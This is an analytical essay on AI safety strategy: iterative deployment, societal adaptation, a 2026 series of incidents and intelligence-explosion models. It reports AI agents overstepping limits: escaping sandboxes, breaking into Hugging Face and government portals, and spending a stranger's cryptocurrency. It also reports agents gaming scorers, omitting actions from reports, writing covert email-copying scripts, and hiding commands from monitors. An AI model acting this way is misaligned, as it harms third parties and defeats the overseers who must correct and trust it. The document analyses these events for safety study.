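OpenAI's argument depends more on how one system differs from the next than on how society absorbs AI. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, with AI going from solving toy problems to changing the world. In that "discontinuous" world, developers could practise for the jump only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

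OpenAI now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous, it says, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In this approach, which it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI tests a model, releases it, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies what it learns to the next model. Meanwhile, the public has time to get used to each step.

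For today's systems, there is a good case for handling risks as they arise. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Users find problems like this within days, even though developers can easily overlook them in the lab.

Under iterative deployment, OpenAI can still limit the release of a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. It may keep the model in a secure setting, offer it only to trusted users, or release tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. OpenAI also warns that lessons from earlier models may not hold for systems trained differently.

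Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, liked most of the document but objected to its account of GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage was closely involved in deciding how to release GPT-2, and he says nobody based that decision on the idea that AI would arrive in one jump. OpenAI released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage, as iterative deployment recommends. Brundage worries that if caution over GPT-2 is now treated as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a later model may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

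Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small. He isn't convinced that the changes between OpenAI's systems will always be that small. A developer can therefore check whether the method still applies by measuring how much each model differs from the one before.

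A more basic objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives a single author's opinion, first argues that "continuous" progress can be predictable without being manageable. Forecasters usually call progress continuous if it follows the trend in past data, however steep. OpenAI itself expects the world after artificial general intelligence to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and it expects the transformation to begin within a few years.

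The author argues that being scientific doesn't require running an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. People can reason from evidence they already have, such as the extinction of many large animals around the time humans arrived in their regions. The author also criticizes OpenAI's hope that more capable AI will help with alignment, because nobody knows whether a system would become able to solve alignment before it became able to cause a catastrophe.

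This argument doesn't show that any particular model is too dangerous to release, and it has force only for someone who already thinks a fatal outcome is reasonably likely. But it does show that iterative deployment isn't enough by itself. Survivable failures are the first of the five conditions for adaptation, but a developer can't learn from even a long series of them which future model will fail in a way nobody survives. Someone has to recognise that model before its release. OpenAI relies on testing for this, so the safety of its method depends on whether the tests catch that model.

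### Changing AI or changing society

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from a distinction between two ways of reducing risk, which doesn't depend on slow diffusion or small steps between models. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI systems exist or who can use them, such as by training a model to refuse certain requests or limiting access to it. Adaptation leaves the AI as it is and changes the rest of society so that the AI does less harm. Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

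Advocates of handling AI risks as they arise expect capability-modifying interventions, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. The computing needed to train GPT-3, a 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, a company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By one estimate, 29 organisations have since trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers will leave out safeguards, some users will remove them, and some models will leak. Restrictions also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss viruses is less useful to a medical student.

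Their framework follows a harm through five stages: the development of a capability, its diffusion, its use, an initial harm and the wider impact. Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion. Adaptation acts on the later stages. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence prevents that use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

One of their worked examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, which requires neither a malicious user nor a sudden escape. Institutions come to rely on AI systems because they seem to make decisions faster or better than people, and the systems might eventually replace company directors, policymakers or military commanders. Their work becomes too complicated for people to check unaided, so institutions start to rely on AI auditors too. The initial harm occurs when AI systems make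 high-stakes decisions on a large scale without effective human oversight. The impact could include discriminatory decisions or an escalating war, and the damage could be permanent if the systems are badly misaligned.

| Stage | What society could do |
|---|---|
| Avoidance | Limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials for new drugs |
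| Defence | Require human involvement in certain decisions, audit AI decisions before anyone acts on them, and protect whistleblowers |
| Remedy | Let government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers, as competition authorities act against harmful companies, and share reports of incidents |

The remedies only work if the government can still enforce its decisions. An agency could probably remove a harmful AI system from one company, but it would struggle if the whole economy depended on similar systems, or if the agency relied on them too. In those cases, most of the protection has to come from avoiding harm, which means acting before there is much evidence of it.

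Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to repeatedly assess risks, choose possible responses, then carry them out and measure the results. They acknowledge that this process can go badly, as when people took decades to act on smoking after they understood its effects. AI is changing faster, its effects are harder to trace, and some damage may be irreversible even if a harmful process lasts only a short time.

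They therefore want adaptation to work alongside limits on AI. Their recommendations include staged release, in which a developer gives a model to more people step by step so that everyone else has longer to prepare, and using the most advanced systems for defence before similar ones become widely available. Both use control over AI to gain time for adaptation, so they become less useful if other developers catch up with the leading models very quickly.

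### The reply from the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It was published by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies use their own systems to set off an intelligence explosion. The group expects AI to start recursively improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that arguments about what AI can't do no longer matter. It calls this the key disagreement, but some of the others would remain even if this one were settled.

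One dispute is over how quickly people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. It argues that the least cautious users set the pace. When an untested update led Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler", the company took it down briefly, and people kept asking it for facts after it returned.

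Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI is different from depending on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but often for routine jobs such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The two figures for doctors, 76 and 12 percent, are so far apart that the surveys must have used very different questions or sampled very different doctors. Better data on how often people use AI, and for what, could resolve much of this disagreement.

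Even if we knew how fast AI was being adopted, we would learn less about safety than either side implies. Average adoption matters for jobs and economic growth, but a criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out. Slow adoption can even make things worse if the slow adopters are the ones who need protection, like the hospitals that WannaCry hit.

The sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the AI Futures Project thinks self-driving cars have taken decades because AI learns too little from each example, and it sees no reason for that weakness to last. This is a good reply about driving but a less convincing one about medicine or economic policy, where an experiment may take years to show a result however much the researcher learns from it. The group suggests that AI could extract social knowledge from the hundreds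 of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. Those conversations may help with some questions, but they can't replace a drug trial.

The disagreement about control depends much more on recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and access restrictions are valuable while AI is close to human ability, and that they might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable. It doubts they would hold against a superintelligence. It argues that ordinary cybersecurity relies on three assumptions: that some parts of the system, such as a spam filter, can definitely be trusted, that your enemies won't spend a government's resources on attacking you specifically, and that hackers can't overthrow the legal order that protects you. An intelligence agency can't make these assumptions, so it has to worry about its staff's loyalty as well as its computers'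 security, and aligning AI is the equivalent of ensuring that loyalty.

The possibility that the defenders' AI could be misaligned too is a serious challenge to the comparison with computer security. Better defensive tools are one of the five conditions for adaptation, and they would not help in that case. How soon this becomes a practical worry depends on how capable AI gets and how fast.

An intelligence explosion through recursive self-improvement would not have to wait for AI to diffuse into hospitals or factories. AI companies are expert users, face little regulation, and already use their newest models in their own research. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligence could then help remove the remaining obstacles to diffusion, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that better technical design could overcome such obstacles.

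Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) offers some support for handling AI risks as they arise. Even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies would have to redesign their work and governments would have to develop expertise. This seems plausible for AI's economic effects but is less reassuring about safety, because a misaligned system, or a thief with a copy of its weights, could do harm before ordinary companies had reorganised.

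Neither side expects recursive self-improvement to begin in a single jump. The AI Futures Project compares the growth it expects to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down.

Another disagreement is about how to act when nobody knows how large a risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out. The AI Futures Project compares this to early March 2020, when some people thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to worry about because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China, and waiting for proof used up the time to prepare. The comparison is a little unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to fund research on risks and build early warning systems. But they would wait for stronger evidence before accepting restrictive measures, and data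 about today's AI won't settle how much evidence is enough.

The two sides want many of the same policies, including transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project describes Narayanan and Kapoor as about 75 percent allies. They also disagree less about open models than their rhetoric suggests. The group expects the big companies' systems to become dangerous well before open ones do, and it mainly wants regulation of those companies and treaties between governments. It says it does not want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone.

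## How well did adaptation work in the AI incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents at several companies escaped their test environments and got into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. AI models also found software flaws much faster than people could fix them. Developers repaired many of these failures, but often late, and some repairs lasted only hours or weeks.

### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

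The most orderly repair involved an OpenAI model designed to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. But during limited internal use, it did things that OpenAI's tests had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

On one task, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asks people to submit them to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox, the isolated environment they ran in, blocked them. This model spent an hour finding a way out and submitted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the approach in record-breaking entries of their own, so OpenAI could not undo the harm, although it was trivial.

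OpenAI suspended access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. The older controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked harmless but together had a result nobody would have approved.

OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low in severity. That seems generous for one case, in which the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented this. Still, OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

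This is how iterative deployment should work. Few people had access, someone was watching, and the fix seems to have held. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the same day its investigators linked its agents to a break-in at another company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The attack on it came out of an OpenAI test of hacking ability, run without many of the safeguards the company uses in its products. The agents had no authorised way to use the internet or communicate, but they found ways to do both, then looked for help with the test on other companies' systems. According to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted 1,206 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack.

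OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who led the later security response didn't grasp its significance. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal software service. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service. The rebuilt service was running by 8 July, but the agents were already back on the internet and had a new message board.

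That repair would have been reasonable for an ordinary security fault, but it failed because the team didn't yet understand that the company's own models were the intruders and would keep trying after somebody closed one route.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

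An OpenAI security alert finally flagged them on 19 July. OpenAI learned that it was the attacker on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It publicly admitted its role the next day.

OpenAI thinks the agents were so persistent partly because they had no safe way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

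OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped. It had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, but wasn't running them on this test. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. These figures support the argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter that known methods would have prevented the incident. However, the figures are OpenAI's own, and its investigators improved their monitoring with hindsight.

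Outsiders have seen only part of what happened. METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour independently, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings of May and June, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports from OpenAI's own technical document. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). No court has ruled on that claim.

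### Did the August safeguards hold?

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It separated its research systems more strictly and required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive a severe alert now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

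OpenAI described these changes on 26 August. Less than four weeks later, on 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, so the pause must have begun on about the day of the incident.

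Detection had therefore improved a great deal since July, even though containment had failed again. OpenAI responded by cutting the training environment off from the internet entirely, a much blunter measure than filtering its access.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. They found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem. They didn't release a new version at the time, so most users went without the fix for eight months.

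METR and Redwood also reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this as of 22 October.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed another incident, in which an agent had written scripts a few weeks earlier to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour may come from training models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads. If OpenAI is right, fixing one weakness helped to create another. Software patches can do this too, but here OpenAI could only guess at the cause.

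### How long did it take for anyone to find out?

The July attack led OpenAI to search its records for other cases. An OpenAI research agent had accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Australia began a forensic investigation because an agent had read non-public files and written files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). Many organisations delete their activity logs after 90 days, so a slightly later warning might have left much less to investigate.

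Other agents had tried to get past protections on American government websites, including the Census Bureau's, though OpenAI says the data they reached was public. In at least 53 cases, an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian article based on BBC reporting, says these users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but OpenAI accepts that this didn't justify what the agents did.

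Kovacs (2026) describes more serious cases in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks*. Models that were supposed to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

By early October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations and expected to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. So the full number of incidents may still be unknown.

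Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September, all in security tests that people had mistakenly left connected to the internet. In one, the model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, it published a malicious software package that real systems installed. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May, also because of a badly configured sandbox. These sandbox mistakes are easy to correct once found, but it is less reassuring that different companies made such similar ones.

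The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also saw models try to deceive people to get what they needed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions the institute recorded, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two.

An October incident shows that knowing about a danger can give little protection against it. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see how agents behave when a task is impossible. It told them to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly ordered them never to give up. About 40 agents started probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had prepared. Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to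 a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one.

AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) gives these figures. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. OpenAI had explained in August that impossible tasks with no safe exit had helped cause the attack on Hugging Face. Trajectory Labs was studying that behaviour and still failed to contain it at first.

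| Case | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal systems | First unauthorised internet access (26 May) to formal security response (5 July) | 40 days |
| OpenAI's internal systems | Rebuilt service running (8 July) to agents back online | Same day |
| Hugging Face | Start of break-in (11 July) to Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | 5 days |
| Hugging Face | Start of break-in to OpenAI's security alert (19 July) | 8 days |
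| Hugging Face | Start of break-in to OpenAI's public admission (21 July) | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | Access (18 June) to notice to the government (10 September) | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest of three breaches (April) to disclosure (30 July) | 3 to 4 months |
| OpenAI's September escape | Unauthorised internet access (20 September) to training pause | About the same day |
| Epoch AI's website | First probing (20 October) to wide press coverage (16 November) | 27 days |

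Delays were shortest when a victim was watching its own systems or a developer was already on high alert, and longest in cases that developers seem to have found by going back through old records. It is hard to say when, or whether, the Australian government would have heard about the Medicare portal incident without the attack on Hugging Face.

### Giving defenders a head start

Software flaws found by AI test the adaptation model more directly, because the harm comes through ordinary bugs and the remedy is an ordinary patch. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to companies that maintain important software, such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. This was meant to let them fix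 their software before attackers had anything as good.

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, so we don't know how reliably the model can do this. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with alert defenders. Anthropic said that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and that other companies would soon build similar models.

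Within weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. Companies that used a publicly available Anthropic model on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

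Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, was patched much more slowly. Its maintainers are often volunteers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It was still early in the usual 90-day period before public disclosure, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time.

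Anthropic publishes a ledger of its open-source findings. It combines findings of all severities, and the totals have grown like this:

| Date in 2026 | Findings | Marked as fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

The May count of fixes comes from *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck* by Shivam. The later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), where Patrick Garrity calls the results "a staggering failure".

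That verdict goes too far. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no person has checked. Garrity counted 5,276 public entries after removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, and the 217 fixes are about 4 percent of those. The ledger also leaves out what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products and, it seems, some open-source repairs. Garrity traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Some duplicates may also be flaws that someone else has already found and repaired.

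Even so, 15 recorded fixes in eight weeks is very few. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates and was short of people to check the rest. It now offers a scanner that lets maintainers ask for findings and do the checking themselves, which shifts part of the reviewer shortage to volunteers. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, assessed 34 of the reports he received and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

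VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, so fast discovery and slow repair had not led to a wave of attacks through them by November. But the unrepaired flaws could become dangerous if attackers get models that can find them, and Anthropic expects such models to spread.

### The PHP emergency

This worry became concrete in October with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites. Researchers at the security company Calif had used an OpenAI model to find the first, a critical flaw, in August. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) notes that a person chose where to look. Another company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and the second one. An attacker could in some cases use the pair, known as PHP2Shell, to take control of a web server.

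The faulty code dated from at least 2012. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but hadn't thought it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

Everyone was supposed to release the fix together, but the details leaked two days early, one company published its patch ahead of time, and the foundation rushed out its own on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the foundation's patch. The first confirmed intrusion came three days after the patch. In the WannaCry case, organisations had 59 days between the patch and the attack.

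Some organisations responded quickly. Webglobe, a web-hosting company with 1,200 servers, updated all supported versions of PHP in about three hours, according to the sponsored Lupa.cz article *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. The oldest versions took until the end of the next day because Webglobe had to write those fixes itself. At the time, 73 percent of PHP installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported.

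Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who couldn't patch to go offline. As a precaution, London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services shut down websites, parts of Wikipedia went offline, and Australia's cyber security agency took down the site that carried its advice.

Three weeks later there had been millions of reported attack attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Many of the reported attempts were probably harmless. Webglobe recorded thousands of suspicious requests and concluded that most came from scanners looking for vulnerable servers. The flaws were also harder to exploit on a real website than in a demonstration. So the low damage doesn't prove that servers were patched before attackers could exploit them.

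Researchers using AI then found another hole in PHP that let an attacker do the same thing. This time, when The Blaze's *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) described the hole on 24 November, a patch was available and nobody had reported an attack.

Three teams reportedly found the PHP2Shell flaws within about five weeks of one another, after the code had gone unrepaired for 14 years. If AI tools lead people to the same flaws, software companies that check their own code first have an advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But a flaw that one AI-assisted team finds then probably won't stay secret for long, which leaves less time to fix it.

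### How much should these repairs reassure anyone?

The known harm was survivable, and people made real repairs. Hugging Face lost a limited amount of private data. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents in July but only about one day in September. Companies published embarrassing details, outside researchers found more weaknesses, and many website operators patched PHP within hours. Someone who expects AI safety to develop as computer security did could reasonably see 2026 as a rough early year.

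Critics see the same year as a warning about the limits of adaptation. In July, the security researcher Katie Moussouris said that AI laboratories and government evaluators needed ways to contain escaping agents, monitor them and tell the victims. "None exist today," she added in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue, triggering 'unprecedented' breach*. Since then, monitoring has clearly improved and disclosure has improved somewhat, but containment failed again in September at the company with the most reason to get it right, and in October at a smaller one.

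Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Hindustan Times conference in November that significant losses of control were already happening. He said they had so far been confined to computer networks but could easily occur in financial markets. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. News of the Hugging Face attack must have led people to report more, so the increase is weak evidence about how the agents themselves had changed.

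Critics also stress that OpenAI had to stop training to make its repairs. Website owners took their servers offline in October for the same reason, so that alone doesn't set AI apart from cybersecurity. But a pause requires someone who controls the system and is willing to accept the delay. OpenAI could stop its own training runs, though it could not have recalled a model whose weights were already on other people's computers.

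More troublingly, the harm stayed small partly because the agents were looking for help with a test. They crashed an internal service, which prompted the first security response. METR and Redwood found agents disguising their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed, but the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the staff. Better detection since July would help against agents that hide from people, but no incident has yet shown how much.

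Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September that a more capable swarm with similar tendencies could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (IBTimes UK, *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, 2026). He was calling for slower AI development, and his forecast may be wrong. But after the first unauthorised internet access in May, OpenAI took 128 days to move to a training environment without any internet access in October. If Amodei's shorter estimate of six months is right, there is time for only one more repair of that length.

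## How could AI progress turn into an intelligence explosion?

Whether a 128-day repair comes in time depends on how much AI changes in the meantime. AI progress has been fast but fairly steady for the last few years. People who expect an intelligence explosion think progress will accelerate once AI does most AI research. Whether they are right depends mainly on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

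### Good's argument and its hidden premise

I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and he concluded that human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good wanted this to happen, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

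Good's argument shows that a machine could improve on itself, but not by how much or how quickly. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the next adds 5 points, the next 2.5, and so on. The improvements never stop, but their total never exceeds 20 points. To get an explosion, Good must also assume that each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least no harder, for the machine that has to find it. The problems themselves can still get harder, as they do in most fields, if the machine's ability grows at least as fast.

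In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom wrote this as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{effort}}{\text{resistance}}$$

Nick Bostrom models the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it ("optimization power") divided by its resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). While people do the research, effort doesn't depend much on how good the AI is. Once AI does most of the research, every improvement adds to the effort. If effort then grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Growth is faster than exponential if resistance falls and slower if it rises. The formula is hard to use because there is no agreed unit of intelligence, and resistance can rise on one scale while it falls on another.

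In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a related question about how much a mind gains when it uses its thinking to become better at thinking. The gains grow with each round if every unit of improvement leads to more than one further unit, and shrink toward zero if it leads to less than one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this with a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It depends on how much a better AI could raise research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next system, and how much harder further progress has become. Suppose a small improvement in AI could raise research productivity by 3 percent, but half of this is lost because people can't review the extra work fast enough. If research has meanwhile become 1 percent harder, the reproduction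 number is 1.5, which is above 1, so the gains grow from one generation to the next.

Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. A company can speed up its research by spending more money without changing the reproduction number, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. It can also be above 1 for the industry while it is below 1 for every company. Suppose a one-unit gain at either of two companies leads to 0.7 more units at the same company and, because they copy each other, 0.4 units at the other. Each unit then leads to 1.1 more across the two companies, although neither could sustain the process alone.

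### A research workforce that can be copied

Chan and colleagues made the argument more practical in September 2026. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they call the explosion far from certain.

An intelligence explosion could start with AI that only matches expert AI researchers, if it costs about as much to run as today's systems. A developer can copy such a model and run the copies in parallel, whereas a human expert takes decades to train. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

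The estimate of millions starts with OpenAI's hardware, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

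This estimate depends heavily on how much computation AI needs to do expert work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a less favourable case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The first AI able to do all the research might have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Better software would reduce the computation needed, so this would probably only delay the large AI workforce.

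A thousand times as many researchers wouldn't produce a thousand times the progress, because they would duplicate each other's work and some steps can't begin until others finish. Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many researchers today. That is probably true, but losing nine in ten researchers could slow progress far more than adding millions would speed it up.

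The other half of the mechanism is feedback, because better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the task. If better software accounted for all of that fall, the same hardware could run 100 times as many AI researchers after about eight months to two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of it, so the growth would take somewhat longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

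Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software from feedback through chip technology and chip production. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can start using an improved model immediately, while new chips usually need years of manufacturing and construction. In a software intelligence explosion, all the progress comes from better algorithms and the amount of hardware stays the same, which makes the process fairly easy to model.

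### How does the returns model work?

Eth and Davidson imagine a laboratory where AIs write research papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AIs.

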